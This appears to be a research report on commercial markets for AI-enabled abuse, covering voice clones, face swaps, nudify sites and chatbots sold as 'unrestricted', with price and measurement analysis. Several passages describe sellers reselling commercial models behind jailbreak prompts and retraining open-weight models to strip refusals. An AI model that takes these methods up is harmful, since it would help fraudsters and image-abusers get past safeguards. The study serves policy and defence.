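# Markets for AI-enabled abuse: what model refusals prevent and where else to intervene

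## What is sold, who buys it and what a model refusal is

A misuse market is the trade in ready-made tools, access or labour for abuse that AI makes possible. Sellers compete for customers, who need little skill. Some customers want a cloned voice to defraud a stranger's parents. Others want a fake nude of a woman they know, a different face for a video call, or a chatbot that will write what mainstream ones won't. AI companies train their models to turn down many such requests. When a model declines to carry out a request it judges harmful, this is called a refusal. Someone who meets a refusal can go to an intermediary, a seller who obtains AI capability and resells it in a form that suits abuse.

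### The main products

Fraudsters buy voices and faces. To clone a voice, the buyer supplies a recording of the person and gets a tool that speaks any text in that person's voice. Ten seconds of audio can be enough, according to Group-IB, a security company that monitors criminal forums. Biometric Update, a trade news site, puts the price of off-the-shelf cloning at under $10 a month. Group-IB's *Weaponized AI* (2026) lists prices of $1,000 to $3,000 for systems that provide generated speech or AI coaching for whole phone calls. Quality is no longer much of an obstacle. Lyu (2025) wrote in *2026 will be the year you get fooled by a deepfake* that voice cloning had passed the "indistinguishable threshold".

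Live face swapping replaces a caller's face with someone else's during a video call. The buyer supplies pictures of the face and gets software that feeds the altered video into an ordinary call. A reporter tried one such product for 404 Media's *‘HELLO BOSS’* and watched their own face move on another person's body in a Microsoft Teams meeting. The software ran on a gaming laptop, and the swap held when that person pinched their cheek and covered their nose. Group-IB lists packages of this kind at $1,000 to $10,000. The World Economic Forum's *Unmasking Cybercrime* (2026) analyzed 17 face-swapping tools and found that many were imperfect, but some were already convincing enough in real time to undermine remote identity checks.

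Kaspersky, another security company, had earlier found deepfake services advertised at $300 to $20,000 per minute. VOI's *Kaspersky Finds Deepfake Service Prices On Darknet Cheaper* gives the newer starting prices as $50 for a fake video and $30 for a fake voice message. But Kaspersky also thinks it quite likely that many of these adverts are scams on the buyers, so they are good evidence of asking prices but weak evidence of what buyers receive.

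A nudify tool requires less from its user than any of these. The user uploads one ordinary photograph, often just of a face, and gets back a fake nude or, on some sites, a sexual video. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *Mapping the 'Nudify' Tools Ecosystem* (2026) describes a predictable pricing pattern, with one to five free images, then $0.10 to $0.50 for each additional image or $9.99 to $19.99 for a monthly subscription. *The Tools and Tolls of AI Nudification* (Gibson, Butler and colleagues, 2025) examined twenty sites as they stood in August 2024 and found an average price of $0.64 and, in some cases, waits of only 15 seconds. Nineteen of the sites focused explicitly on undressing women, and none checked whether the person in the photograph had agreed.

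People also pay human makers to produce custom deepfakes. The buyer describes the scene and names the person or sends pictures, and the maker delivers an image, a video, or an add-on model that the buyer can use to produce more. The best historical price data come from a forum for sexual deepfake videos that shut down in May 2025. *Characterizing the MrDeepFakes Sexual Deepfake Marketplace* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2024) found only 58 posts there that stated a price, with an average of $87.50 and a range from $1 to $1,500. The price depended partly on how much footage of the target's face the maker could find, because having less footage made the job harder.

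Similar work has since appeared on a mainstream freelance site. Dawoud, Cuevas and Sundara Raman, in *From Underground to Mainstream Marketplaces*, identified 593 listings there for sexually explicit AI content. For one $15 listing, the buyer sends a description and, optionally, a reference photograph. Median prices across the site's AI categories were $10 to $25, and the most expensive explicit packages cost up to $600 for work such as training a custom model. Prices are lower for the paid requests that users post on a large platform for sharing AI image models. Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer (2026), in *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes*, collected 4,847 of these requests and found that the explicit ones paid $6 on average. Real people were the subject of 323 requests, of which 289 targeted women and only 24 were openly explicit.

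The remaining product is a chatbot that its seller advertises as unrestricted. The buyer types a request and gets back text or computer code, such as a romance-scam script, a piece of malware or a phishing email (a message that tricks its reader into handing over a password). Group-IB reports subscription prices of $30 to $200 a month. *An Update on the State of Criminal AI*, by Ciancaglini and Sancho, examines a $300 chatbot whose seller claimed to run an uncensored model on private machines, but the evidence pointed to a mainstream commercial model in disguise. A buyer can instead pay about $30 once for instructions on jailbreaking, which means wording a request so that a mainstream model does what it would otherwise refuse.

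### How abuse became a commodity

A trade is commoditised when the product is standard and cheap, buyers can switch sellers without losing anything, and using the product takes no particular skill. Customer support matters because it substitutes for skill the buyer lacks.

Cybercrime went through this change before generative AI arrived, as Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) describe in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*. In the 1980s, a small number of fairly skilled people built their own tools and used them to break into networks. Larger communities formed in the 1990s, and beginners started out using other people's tools, which they barely understood. A market for such tools followed, but the tools were hard to use, so people also began selling help with configuring them. Eventually, sellers could make more money by keeping the tools and selling access and help together. A customer who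 might once have bought a program for hijacking computers could now rent time on a network of computers that someone else had hijacked.

The market for sexual deepfakes has quickly changed in the same way. Makers used to have to search forum threads for model files and find the computing power to run them, or pay someone who had. Gibson and colleagues compare the $87.50 commission with the $0.64 nudify image and conclude that barriers have collapsed. That comparison exaggerates the fall, since a custom video is a bigger product than a still image, but their other findings also suggest that access has become easier. The sites advertise familiar payment methods, offer customer support, and in twelve cases let buyers sign in with a Google account. Some pay commissions of up to 50% to people who bring in customers. Several sell the service wholesale, so that a customer can rebrand it, set new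 prices and open another nudify site. Sites that share a supplier are nearly interchangeable, which is a problem for anyone planning to close them one at a time.

The other products are less like commodities. Live face-swap software costs several thousand dollars, which makes it closer to business equipment. Unrestricted chatbots come with pricing tiers, regular updates and a help desk, but it is less clear that they help beginners much. Group-IB, which sells protection against this sort of crime, describes novices launching sophisticated attacks for the price of a streaming subscription. Hughes and colleagues drew on a collection of more than 100 million forum and chat posts and found little sign that generative AI had lowered the skill barrier to hacking; low-skilled users got more out of existing scripts. The larger effects were in work that was already heavily automated, such as running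 social media bots and some romance scams. The forum evidence probably deserves more weight than the prices, because it bears on what people did with the tools. But it is early evidence, and the models have kept improving.

### Three kinds of buyer

The effect of a measure depends a good deal on who encounters it. Casual users, whom nudify sellers try to attract, have no technical skill, spend little or nothing, and may be motivated only by curiosity or a grudge. *New Study Examines Features and Policies for 29 AI ‘Undressing’ Apps* (Bernard, 2025) summarises research by Kaylee Williams, a doctoral candidate at Columbia Journalism School, who found that 26 of the 29 apps had a free trial or free tier and around two thirds rewarded users for recruiting others. Casual users are the most likely to give up when they meet friction, meaning the added cost, delay or skill that a measure imposes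 on someone it does not fully stop.

This report returns several times to the small-scale offender, who works alone or with a few partners, either for money or to keep control over another person. This offender will pay for a subscription, follow instructions and try a second seller if the first one disappears, and can afford the $10 voice clone and the $30 chatbot.

Organised groups have staff, money and a division of labour, and they buy equipment. Group-IB describes one seller's call-centre platform for fraud, in which a language model follows live scam conversations and suggests persuasive replies to the operators. A group that can pay for such a system can also cope with a closed account or a week's delay. State-backed hackers have even more resources and pick particular targets. They are at most marginal customers in this trade, and Ciancaglini and Sancho warn against inferring ordinary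 criminals' habits from theirs.

This description of the buyers does not rank them by the harm they do. A teenager can do grave harm to a classmate with a fake image made for free, and Han and colleagues cite earlier research that found the harm to the person shown did not depend on how realistic the fake was.

### Refusals and other safeguards

A safeguard is any measure that an AI provider takes against misuse. Refusal is the safeguard built into the model's own behaviour. It can also affect people who study abuse. When Ghosh and colleagues tried to use OpenAI's GPT models to sort the paid requests by theme, the models consistently refused prompts that contained extremely explicit images. The researchers avoided the refusals by sending only the titles and descriptions of those requests.

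They also used a filter, OpenAI's moderation service, which is a separate system that scores an image for sexual or violent content and flags it above some level. It flagged something in 1,476 of the 4,704 requests that came with pictures. Whoever runs the service decides what a flag should trigger. Other safeguards concern the customer more than the content. Account checks establish who is asking, monitoring can reveal patterns across many requests, and a ban ends access. Bans can be very effective where they apply. For example, Ciancaglini and Sancho describe malware that uses a commercial model to generate fresh code while it runs. The malware can no longer get new code once the provider notices and revokes the access key.

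All of these customer-level measures need a provider between the user and the model. A hosted model has one because it runs on the provider's computers. In January 2026 there was an outcry because Grok, the chatbot that xAI had integrated into the social network X, was making sexualised versions of women's photographs on request. xAI changed the rules for all its users in under a week, limiting access to paying users on 9 January and adding safeguards against "undressing" edits on 14 January. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue still counted more than 15,000 posts making such requests in March, but Grok appeared to have stopped fulfilling them.

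The developer of an open-weight model publishes its parameters, the numbers that training produced, and anyone can download, run and alter them. The developer may well have trained the model to refuse some requests, but anyone who has the file can train those refusals out. The developer has no record of this, no account to close and no way to recall the copy. Much of the altering uses LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a light form of retraining that can teach an image model one person's face from a handful of photographs. Of the paid requests that Ghosh and colleagues collected, well over half (2,984) asked for a LoRA.

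Sellers seem to choose their models with this in mind. Dawoud and colleagues found that 24.3% of the explicit freelance listings mentioned Stable Diffusion, an open-weight image model, while 4.2% mentioned Midjourney, a hosted one. Ordinary AI artists on the same site preferred Midjourney (47.4%). The balance between open-weight and hosted models may be different for text. Ciancaglini and Sancho judged that no uncensored model then available for download matched the commercial one behind the $300 chatbot.

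Whether a model counts as hosted depends on who runs the computer. If a company runs an open-weight model for its customers, the model is hosted for them, and the company can enforce rules on it. Websites that store such models for download can also decide what they carry. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026), a map of the technology behind fake intimate images, counts these sites among the infrastructure that the abuse relies on.

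### Why a model often cannot see the harm

Suppose someone asks a chatbot for a phone script for selling an investment, with a friendly opening, answers for people who want to talk to their family first, and a reason to decide this week. Sales teams often want scripts like this. A fraudster whose investment does not exist could ask for one in the same words and read out the answer unchanged. The harm is that the customer will lose their money, and nothing in the request reveals this.

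The model could ask what the script is for, but the fraudster will lie. It could refuse all such requests, but that would also turn away honest salespeople, who are presumably far more numerous. The model can't see most of the evidence that would distinguish the two, such as the bank account that receives the money or the complaints that follow. The provider may have a little more information, for instance that one account has requested the same script in nine languages overnight.

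Some requests reveal more of their purpose. A request to remove a woman's clothes in an uploaded photograph contains most of the information needed to judge it, but the picture doesn't show whether she consented. In Ghosh and colleagues' data, four requests came from people who said that the person shown was themselves or their spouse, which nobody could check. Dawoud and colleagues note that adult performers might have good reasons to commission synthetic images of themselves, and that no system exists to verify that a likeness belongs to the person ordering it. General editing tools raise the same problem, because the fashion industry uses clothes-changing software for its ordinary work.

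Anyone who has to act against this trade therefore needs to know how much harm refusals prevent. That depends on what refused users do next. If a fraudster gets an equally good script from another chatbot ten minutes later, the refusal has only caused a ten-minute delay. They also need to know which measures act on the trade itself, through its sellers, payments, advertising and supply of models. Such measures don't require anyone to judge a stranger's intentions from a single request.

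## Measuring the size of the market and the harm

People who study misuse markets rely mainly on five measures, listed here roughly from strongest to weakest: losses that victims report, payments that investigators trace, traffic to sellers' sites, sellers' listings, and mentions on criminal forums. Each is weaker than the one before because it is further from the harm. A mention of a chatbot on a forum may be idle talk, whereas people who report a loss have usually lost money. None of the five measures can isolate what AI added to a crime.

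### Losses that victims report

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center collects reports of online crime from the public. Its report for 2025 was the first to label complaints that involve AI. PPC Land, a trade news site, gives the totals as 22,364 complaints and $893 million in losses. That is 2.2% of the slightly more than one million complaints the center received that year, and 4.3% of the $20.877 billion in reported losses. Because the label is new, there is no earlier figure to compare these with.

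Staff applied the label only when the victim's own account mentioned AI. Someone who wires money after an email from a fake chief executive can't tell whether a chatbot wrote it, and the FBI accepts that many victims don't realise how much AI was involved. Staff could also have labelled fraud that didn't use AI, because a complaint about a bogus AI trading program mentions AI even if the fraudster used none.

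The AI share varies a lot when one sets the labelled losses beside the FBI's totals for each type of fraud:

| Type of fraud | All reported losses, 2025 | Losses labelled AI | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | $8.6 billion | $632 million | 7.3% |
| Employment | $363 million | almost $13 million | about 3.6% |
| Confidence and romance | $929 million | $19 million | 2.0% |
| Business email compromise | $3.0 billion | $30 million | 1.0% |
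| Tech and customer support | $2.1 billion | $19 million | 0.9% |

Victims can notice AI when investment fraudsters use fake videos of celebrities, or when fake job applicants alter their faces in interviews, where the lips may not match the words. But in business email compromise, where a criminal impersonates an executive or other official to obtain a payment, AI often only writes the text. The shares may therefore reflect how visible AI is to the victim as much as how often criminals use it. People aged 60 and over filed 20% of all complaints but only 14% of the AI-labelled ones. They may encounter AI less often or be less likely to recognise it.

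The FBI has no separate total for voice cloning. Its closest figure covers distress scams, in which a caller imitates a relative in an emergency. Losses to these scams were a little over $5 million, or about 0.6% of the AI-labelled losses. The figure leaves out cloned voices in other frauds, such as a phone call that backs up a fake executive's email. It also depends on victims' guesses about whether the voice was cloned. Those guesses can be wrong, because distress scams are older than voice cloning and a frightened grandparent can mistake a stranger's voice for a grandchild's.

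The average AI-labelled complaint involved a loss of about $40,000, nearly twice the $21,000 average for all complaints. Much of this proportional difference reflects the type of fraud rather than the use of AI. Investment fraud, which causes large losses with or without AI, accounts for 71% of the money lost in AI-labelled complaints. The AI-labelled investment cases averaged $145,000, about 24% more than the $117,000 average for cryptocurrency investment fraud as a whole.

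According to academic research cited by Thomson Reuters, 85% of victims never report. The Consumer Federation of America has tried to correct for this. It estimates true losses of $148.2 billion in 2025, including $6.3 billion from AI-enabled fraud, according to beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026). Both numbers are about seven times the FBI's, so AI's share of losses is about the same. The correction doesn't account for victims who report a fraud without noticing that it involved AI.

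So $893 million is probably well below the losses in frauds that used AI. But it is not a lower limit on the losses that AI caused, because some of those frauds would have succeeded with a human scriptwriter or a stolen photograph. Estimating the harm a refusal prevents requires comparing losses with and without the AI's help, and complaint forms cannot show what victims would have lost without it.

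Sexual images rarely produce a financial loss to report, so the closest equivalent is a survey of victims. In a 2025 article for Indicator, a publication on digital deception, Lakatos and a colleague cited a Save the Children survey of young people in Spain. One in five respondents said that someone had targeted them with a deepfake nude while they were minors. Such surveys depend on how people understand the question, and people can't report an image they don't know about. But the surveys count people harmed, unlike the other measures for nudify tools.

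### Payments that investigators trace

A blockchain is a public ledger of cryptocurrency transfers. Chainalysis and similar companies work out which addresses belong to criminals, then add up what those addresses receive. This method doesn't rely on victims coming forward, but it misses addresses that nobody has identified. Chainalysis' *The 2025 Crypto Crime Report* (2025) put illicit transfers in 2023 at $46.1 billion. A year earlier, the company's estimate for 2023 had been $24.2 billion, and much of the increase came from criminal organisations it had identified since. The latest year's figure is always incomplete, so an apparent fall may only mean that investigators haven't caught up.

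Garcia (2026) reported in *Mass texts and EZ-Pass phishing* that Chainalysis's worldwide total for crypto scams in 2025 was $17 billion. The FBI alone received reports of $11.4 billion in losses involving cryptocurrency that year, though some of those losses came from crimes other than scams. Still, if most victims don't report their losses, $17 billion looks low.

Chainalysis also made a comparison that people now often cite as evidence of what AI does for fraudsters. Investment Executive explains that the company looked for blockchain payments from known scammers to sellers of AI tools. Operations with such payments received an average of $3.2 million, compared with $719,000 for those without. The Next Web's *Crypto impersonation scams grew 1,400% as AI supercharged fraud* describes this as the same operation reaching more people and converting more of them into victims.

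But these were different operations. A large fraud group buys more of everything, including phone numbers, staff, lists of targets and AI. It would probably have out-earned a small one in any case. The daily figures that ForkLog reports are more informative than the headline ones:

| | With payments to AI vendors | Without | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue per day | $4,838 | $518 | 9.3 |
| Transfers per day | 35.1 | 3.89 | 9.0 |
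| Revenue per transfer (calculated) | $138 | $133 | 1.04 |

Almost all of the difference here is in the number of transfers. If AI made each scam more persuasive, victims might also be expected to send more money at a time. Automation could increase the number of transfers by letting the same staff handle more conversations, but so could having nine times the staff. The division is also rough. Investment Executive gives an average loss per scam of $2,764 for 2025, so far above $138 that the daily figures probably describe a different mix of scams or a different kind of average.

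Another bias would make the measured gap too small if AI does help scammers. Those who use a free chatbot, or pay for one by card, are counted in the group without AI. A better test would follow operations before and after their first AI purchase, and compare them with operations of similar size that had just bought something else, such as bulk text messaging. Until someone runs that test, we can conclude from the $3.2 million figure that some high-earning scammers buy AI, but not how much the AI earned them.

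Researchers have had fewer cryptocurrency addresses to trace in the nudify trade. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue found explicit addresses on only 20 of the 181 sites it surveyed. Several payment processors generate a new address for every sale, and an automated scan of a site can't collect those.

### Visitors to nudify sites

Most estimates of the nudify trade start from web traffic. *A Revealing Picture* (Lakatos, 2023), a report for the network-analysis company Graphika, identified 34 providers whose sites had over 24 million unique visitors in September 2023. For 2026, the Institute for Strategic Dialogue counted 181 sites, which together averaged 40.1 million unique visitors a month between December 2025 and March 2026. One site accounted for over 9 million of them.

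Neither the change in total visitors nor the change in the average per provider or site means much. The total rises by 16 million, or about two thirds, but the average falls from roughly 700,000 to 220,000.

One reason is that the lists contain different things. The Institute included face-swap and general image-editing tools if they could produce sexualised pictures of real people. It also counted websites, whereas Lakatos counted providers, and one provider can run several websites. A longer list picks up more traffic even if no one's behaviour has changed.

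Overlap makes this worse, because a person who tries five sites in a month can count as five visitors when someone adds up the sites' totals. The Institute mentions no step to remove such duplicates in describing its method. Given the free trials, people presumably try several sites, so the inflation tends to grow with the length of the list. Fortune (2023) reported Graphika's figure as 24 million people, but a sum of site visitors can't show how many different people visited.

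Both counts also rely on estimates from Similarweb, a company that models traffic rather than observing it directly. Similarweb had no data for 21 of the Institute's 181 sites. Neither visitor total includes people who use bots inside the messaging app Telegram. Lakatos counted those users separately in 2023 and found at least 1 million in 52 Telegram groups.

Following the same sites over time avoids some of these problems. Indicator tracks ten of the leading nudify sites, which had just over 10 million visits in October 2025, 4% more than six months earlier. That looks like a steady trade. But the Institute's top ten had 161 million visits in the three months from December 2025, or about 54 million a month. Although publicity about Grok may have sent some extra people to these sites in January, a fivefold rise within a few months is hard to believe. More likely, the Institute's broader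 definition included some very popular general tools.

To tell whether an enforcement action worked, an evaluator should therefore draw up the list of sites before the action and keep the criteria for inclusion fixed. The evaluator also has to add new addresses as operators move. In *(Don’t) Look at This Photograph*, a 2026 report for Graphika, Patane found Facebook ads for ten domains with slightly different spellings, all leading to identically formatted websites. If a regulator blocked one of those domains and monitored only that address, it would record a complete success while customers kept using the other nine.

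Even a perfect visitor count would be a poor guide to harm, because a visitor who leaves after ten seconds adds as much to the count as one who makes fake nudes of half the pupils in a school year.

### What nudify sites earn

The best-known revenue estimate comes from the same 2025 investigation by Lakatos and Indicator. They reviewed 85 nudify sites and published what they believed was the first estimate of the trade's revenue. Thred reports the figure as about $36 million a year, excluding sales through Telegram.

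That works out at $3 million a month, or about $35,000 per site. To earn that much, the sites would need 300,000 purchases a month at $10 each, near the bottom of the usual subscription range, or 150,000 at $20. Neither number is unreasonable for a trade with millions of visitors. Outsiders can see the prices and estimate the traffic, but those don't show how many visitors pay.

That unknown affects the result more than anything else in the calculation. If one in a thousand of the Institute's 40.1 million monthly visitors spends $10 a month, annual revenue is $4.8 million. If one in fifty spends $20, it is $192 million. Revenue of $36 million would require about 0.75% of visitors to spend $10 each month. These are illustrations for a different and larger set of sites, but they show how widely estimates can vary under plausible assumptions. Free images reduce the share of visitors who pay,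 while regular customers who buy large bundles raise the amount spent.

Sellers' own claims offer a partial check. One prominent site advertises that it has paid over $2.6 million to affiliates, people who earn a commission for bringing in customers. The Institute reports a top commission rate of 40%. If the site's claim is true, affiliates brought in at least $6.5 million in sales, and more if some earned a lower rate. Sales to customers who arrived on their own would add to that. But Patane could not verify the $2.6 million figure, which may cover several years, and a site trying to recruit affiliates has a reason to exaggerate.

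The trade seems to bring in tens of millions of dollars a year, but confidence in this estimate is low. A payment firm with records of actual sales could produce a much better one. For a regulator, the more useful conclusion may be that revenue is small compared with the harm. Free images generate no revenue, so a fall in revenue would not necessarily mean fewer victims.

### Listings and forum mentions

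Listings are better evidence of price and variety than of sales volume. Dawoud and colleagues found 593 freelance listings, but these are offers, and a seller can post several without making a sale. App store download counts are somewhat better evidence of use, though they don't show what users went on to make.

Counting sites also overstates the number of sellers. The Institute closely examined 28 busy nudify sites and found at least 12 clusters of domains that shared an identical icon file, which suggests a common operator. Registration records hid the owner's identity for 144 of the full set of 181 sites. Anyone counting businesses has to link sites by their shared icons, support addresses and terms of service.

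Counting online mentions is easier but gives weaker evidence of public demand, because a keyword search can't distinguish automated promotion from real interest. The Institute's earlier research found 410,592 mentions of nudify-related keywords on social media and other sites over five years, as 404 Media reported. Patane traced more than 74,000 promotional posts for a single nudify service over 11 months to about 45,000 X accounts that were very likely automated. The posts followed 16 templates, and the ones Patane examined got little or no response.

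Criminal forums have less of this advertising and more conversation. In *All the Pieces Matter!*, Sundriyal, Raharja and colleagues (2026) studied Dread, a dark web discussion forum accessed through the anonymity network Tor. They collected 67,976 posts and 305,048 comments made between February 2018 and January 2026 in nine communities about fraud. They then searched these for 32 AI-related expressions, including "ChatGPT", "deepfake" and the names of chatbots marketed to criminals.

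At least one match appeared in 1,102 posts and comments, or 0.30% of the total. Chatbots marketed to criminals accounted for only 109 matches in eight years.

Security companies that sell dark-web monitoring tend to present discussion of AI there as surging, and the Dread data could be presented the same way. Mentions of AI rose about twentyfold, from 1.4 per month before ChatGPT's release to 29.1 per month afterwards. The increase is so large because there were almost no mentions to begin with, and 29 a month is about one a day across nine busy communities. It is hard to interpret a vendor's growth figure without knowing what share of all discussion is about AI.

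Sundriyal and colleagues also divided fraud into six stages, from acquiring technical tools to laundering the proceeds. They conclude that AI has entered mainly at the early stages, where people build tools, obtain stolen data and share techniques. They report that 86% of AI mentions concern these early stages, but their stage-by-stage counts come to 1,064 of 1,102, or 97%. The same stages account for 90.8% of all content in these communities, so the concentration of AI mentions there is less striking than it sounds.

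Mentions of AI were concentrated in the hacking community, which contributed 682 of them and brought up AI in 1.04% of its posts and comments. Without that community, the rates for the early and later stages are nearly the same, at 0.14% and 0.11%. Forgers of identity documents mentioned AI about as often as people sharing fraud techniques did. The two communities that discussed defrauding banks and laundering money together mentioned AI only eight times, first in May 2024.

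This is reasonable evidence that AI had not become a major topic among English-speaking fraudsters on Dread by early 2026, but weaker evidence about what they used. Fraudsters who use a chatbot to polish every email have no particular reason to mention it, and a keyword search would miss anyone who mentioned it in slang. The researchers also excluded the communities that provide customer support for dark-web marketplaces, where buyers of AI tools might have discussed them more. They say they can't tell whether the silence at the later stages reflects little use, slow adoption or discretion. The people who run the largest scams may not post on Dread because they can ask colleagues instead.

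## Finding out which AI models the sellers use

Refusals can only affect a service that depends on a model that refuses. Suppose two sellers each advertise an unrestricted chatbot for $100 a month. One passes customers' requests to a commercial model, with extra wording meant to stop it refusing. The other runs an open-weight model that someone has already trained not to refuse. If the commercial provider makes its model harder to trick, the first chatbot gets worse, and some of its customers may switch to the second, which is unaffected. The two adverts could be identical, so anyone who wants to estimate how much harm refusals prevent, or decide which company to ask for help, has to find out which model each kind of service uses.

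### Where sellers get their models

Some sellers pass their customers' requests to a commercial model, using a paid account or stolen access. The provider handles every request, so its refusals, filters and bans apply unless the seller finds a way around them. Other sellers download an open-weight model and run it beyond its developer's control.

Lawful products with weak safeguards are another source. Someone who wants a cloned voice can subscribe to a voice-over website without going to a criminal seller. Many of these products may themselves run on open-weight models, but a known company operates them and could add a filter, either by choice or because a regulator or app store required it.

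Criminals could also train their own models, which would free them from every AI company's decisions. But training a good model is very expensive, and there is little sign that any criminal group has done it.

### How researchers identify a chatbot's model

*Malla* (Lin, Liao and colleagues, 2024) covers the first year of the chatbot trade. The title is their abbreviation for "malicious applications of large language models". The researchers searched nine underground marketplaces and forums for terms related to language models and collected 13,353 listings from November 2022 to October 2023. Only 25 advertised AI tools for crime. These listings came from 11 sellers, who offered 14 services in total.

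The researchers obtained working copies of nine services, buying seven and getting two as free samples. Three other sellers took their money and sent nothing. Another grew suspicious of their questions and wouldn't sell.

The models behind four services were easy to identify. When the product was a program, the researchers found the model's name in its code. For services on websites, they examined the traffic between their browser and the seller's server. One seller had put a demonstration on a public chatbot platform, where the page showed which model it used.

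Three other sellers ran their own servers, which concealed the model behind them. The researchers repeatedly gave the same prompts to six candidate models, collected 15,114 answers, and trained a classifier to recognise each model by how it answered. The classifier's precision was 87% in tests. It matched each of the three services to a candidate, and the results agreed with the sellers' own statements or with clues in the traffic. However, the classifier can only choose among those six models, so it would have misidentified a service that used any other.

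The remaining two products were jailbreaking prompts, which have no model of their own.

AI companies are in a better position than outside researchers to find out which models the sellers use. A company that suspects a service of reselling its model could subscribe, send a distinctive request and search its own records for that request.

### Chatbots that resell commercial models

Of the seven services whose model Lin and colleagues identified, six ran on OpenAI models and one ran on an altered open-weight model. The researchers also found 198 free chatbots on two public platforms that would produce malicious code, phishing emails or scam websites. Of these chatbots, 174 used GPT-3.5, which was then OpenAI's standard model. Another 22 used other OpenAI and Anthropic models, and only two used an open-weight model. These proportions partly reflect which models the two platforms offered and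 which terms the researchers searched for.

Three of the paid services used older OpenAI models, Davinci-002 and Davinci-003, which the study calls "uncensored", meaning here that they answered harmful requests without jailbreaking. OpenAI hosted these models, and all three services stopped working when it retired them on 4 January 2024. A company that hosts a model can therefore shut down services that depend on it, even if the model never refuses a request. But new services were still appearing in June 2024.

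The study also allows a rough comparison of the services by model. The researchers asked each one for malicious code, using prompts from the sellers' own adverts, and recorded how often they got code at all and how often it compiled, meaning that a computer could process it without errors:

| Underlying model | Services | Replies containing code | Replies whose code compiled |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, trained to refuse | 3 | 14%, 35%, 78% | 5%, 22%, 67% |
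| Older OpenAI models that did not refuse | 3 | 89%, 100%, 100% | 52%, 57%, 65% |
| Altered open-weight model | 1 | 90% | 21% |

Two of the three services on GPT-3.5 failed most of the time. The figures don't separate refusals from other failures, but refusals are a likely cause. When the researchers asked the free chatbots for phishing websites, the chatbots refused on ethical grounds about half the time, even though most of them came with jailbreaking prompts. The third GPT-3.5 service evidently had a better jailbreak, and its code compiled more often than any other service's. The open-weight service nearly always complied but usually wrote code that didn't work. So buyers in 2023 had to choose between a capable model that might refuse and a compliant one that wasn't very good. One service is weak evidence about open-weight models in general, though, and all these models are now very old.

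None of the services did well on harder tasks. The researchers asked for attacks on two known software flaws and ran the 22 programs that compiled, but none succeeded.

Ciancaglini and Sancho, of the security company Trend Micro, report that by the end of 2025 the market had settled around a handful of established services, most of which still resold access to commercial models together with a jailbreak. The supposedly private $300 chatbot appeared to rely on one or more mainstream models, including Google's. Its seller presumably advertised it as private because customers worry about surveillance and bans. The word "self-hosted" in an advert is therefore weak evidence of where a model runs.

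Another tool, available free on a code-sharing site, used Gemini, DeepSeek and Kimi-K2. Ciancaglini and Sancho call all three commercial, but DeepSeek and Kimi-K2 are open-weight. Google could cut off the tool's access to Gemini altogether, but if DeepSeek blocked the tool from its servers, the tool's users could get the same model from another host or run it themselves.

The two researchers found no model that criminals had built themselves and were running on their own infrastructure. One site was asking for investment in such a model and claimed to have raised over $3 million from 147 people, a figure the researchers doubted. They think such models are absent because it is much cheaper to exploit a model on which a legitimate company has already spent billions.

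This account fits the 2023 findings, but it is based on the judgement of experienced observers, not a count. They don't say how many services they examined, and they appear to have analysed only one in technical detail. This finding is also the most likely of those here to become outdated, because sellers will have less reason to depend on commercial providers as open-weight models improve.

### Chatbots built on open-weight models

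Some sellers already use open-weight models, particularly for sexual content. For *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) searched seven directories of AI tools and found 188 web applications that advertised uncensored text generation. According to the paper's introduction, these applications used 543 models, of which 173 were uncensored and derived from 98 open-source models.

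In the detailed results later in the same paper, the researchers instead identified 636 models behind only 65 of the applications, including 173 distinct open-source models, 98 of them uncensored. The two versions can't both be right, but both report that 52 applications used at least one uncensored open-weight model, so this is the safest number to cite. That is 28% of all 188 applications, or 80% of the 65 whose models the researchers identified.

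These findings don't show that most criminal chatbots run on open-weight models. The researchers looked for applications that called themselves uncensored, and two of the seven directories listed only sexual chatbots. Of the 52 applications, 37 offered sexual role-play and 10 offered help with hacking or malicious code. Much sexual role-play has no victim, although the paper cites reports that one application provided prompts involving child sexual abuse. Around 70% of the 52 also offered closed models or models with refusals, sometimes as a more powerful option at a higher price.

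The same researchers searched three criminal forums and found 32 listings that mentioned uncensored open-weight models. Twenty promoted applications, and most of the others gave instructions for building a private chatbot, which would let a buyer do without a seller. Thirty-two is small compared with the 16,106 listings they collected, but any number of people can use one good set of instructions.

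Sellers have many uncensored models to choose from. The researchers identified 11,598 on Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing them, and a random check of 84 found that all were uncensored. About three quarters of the total were compressed versions of other models, so the count overstates the variety. Download counts are also a poor guide to abuse, because people use uncensored models for many purposes. The most popular model on the list, with over 19 million downloads, is a general-purpose one that its developer released without refusals. In tests, retraining models to remove refusals raised the share of harmful prompts they answered from 21% to 78%.

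### Fake nudes and face swaps

Nudify tools typically rely on inpainting, in which a model replaces part of a picture with new content. Lawful photo editors use the same technique to remove a stranger from a photo. To produce nudes, the seller needs a model that has learned what naked bodies look like and has no filter to block the result. Google and other large providers of hosted image models prohibit this use and try to prevent it. Anyone who downloads an open-weight image model can leave out the filter and adapt the model to sexual content or to one person's likeness.

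The available evidence supports this explanation. *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI* (2026) reports that diffusion models, which build a picture by gradually removing random noise, are often the main choice for making fake intimate images. It also cites a study in which open-weight video models were disproportionately used for explicit content. The freelance listings that Dawoud and colleagues collected mentioned an open-weight image model far more often than a hosted one. This evidence is less direct than the chatbot evidence because it comes largely from makers who discuss their methods. A nudify site can hide its model on a server, so researchers would need to trace a good sample of sites, as they did with chatbots, to establish what proportion use each kind of model.

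The developer of Stable Diffusion has since changed its policy to forbid fake intimate images, but this has no practical effect on copies of the model people already have.

Hosted models can cause the same harm if they don't refuse abusive requests. *Dual-Use AI Face Swap Apps Are Mostly Unsafe* (Daffalla, Chao and Zeng, 2026) cites an estimate that Grok was producing 6,700 fake intimate images an hour at its peak, before xAI restricted the feature. Refusals can keep a mainstream product with millions of users from becoming a nudify tool, even if they don't affect the nudify tools that already exist.

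Ordinary phone apps can also make fake nudes by swapping faces. Daffalla and colleagues at Cornell and Georgetown universities searched Apple's and Google's app stores for "face swap" and found 420 apps. They could test 155. Most of the rest didn't let users combine two pictures of their own, had no face-swapping feature or wouldn't run. The researchers tried to put a clothed person's face on a naked body, using four pairs of AI-generated pictures that covered men and women with light and dark skin.

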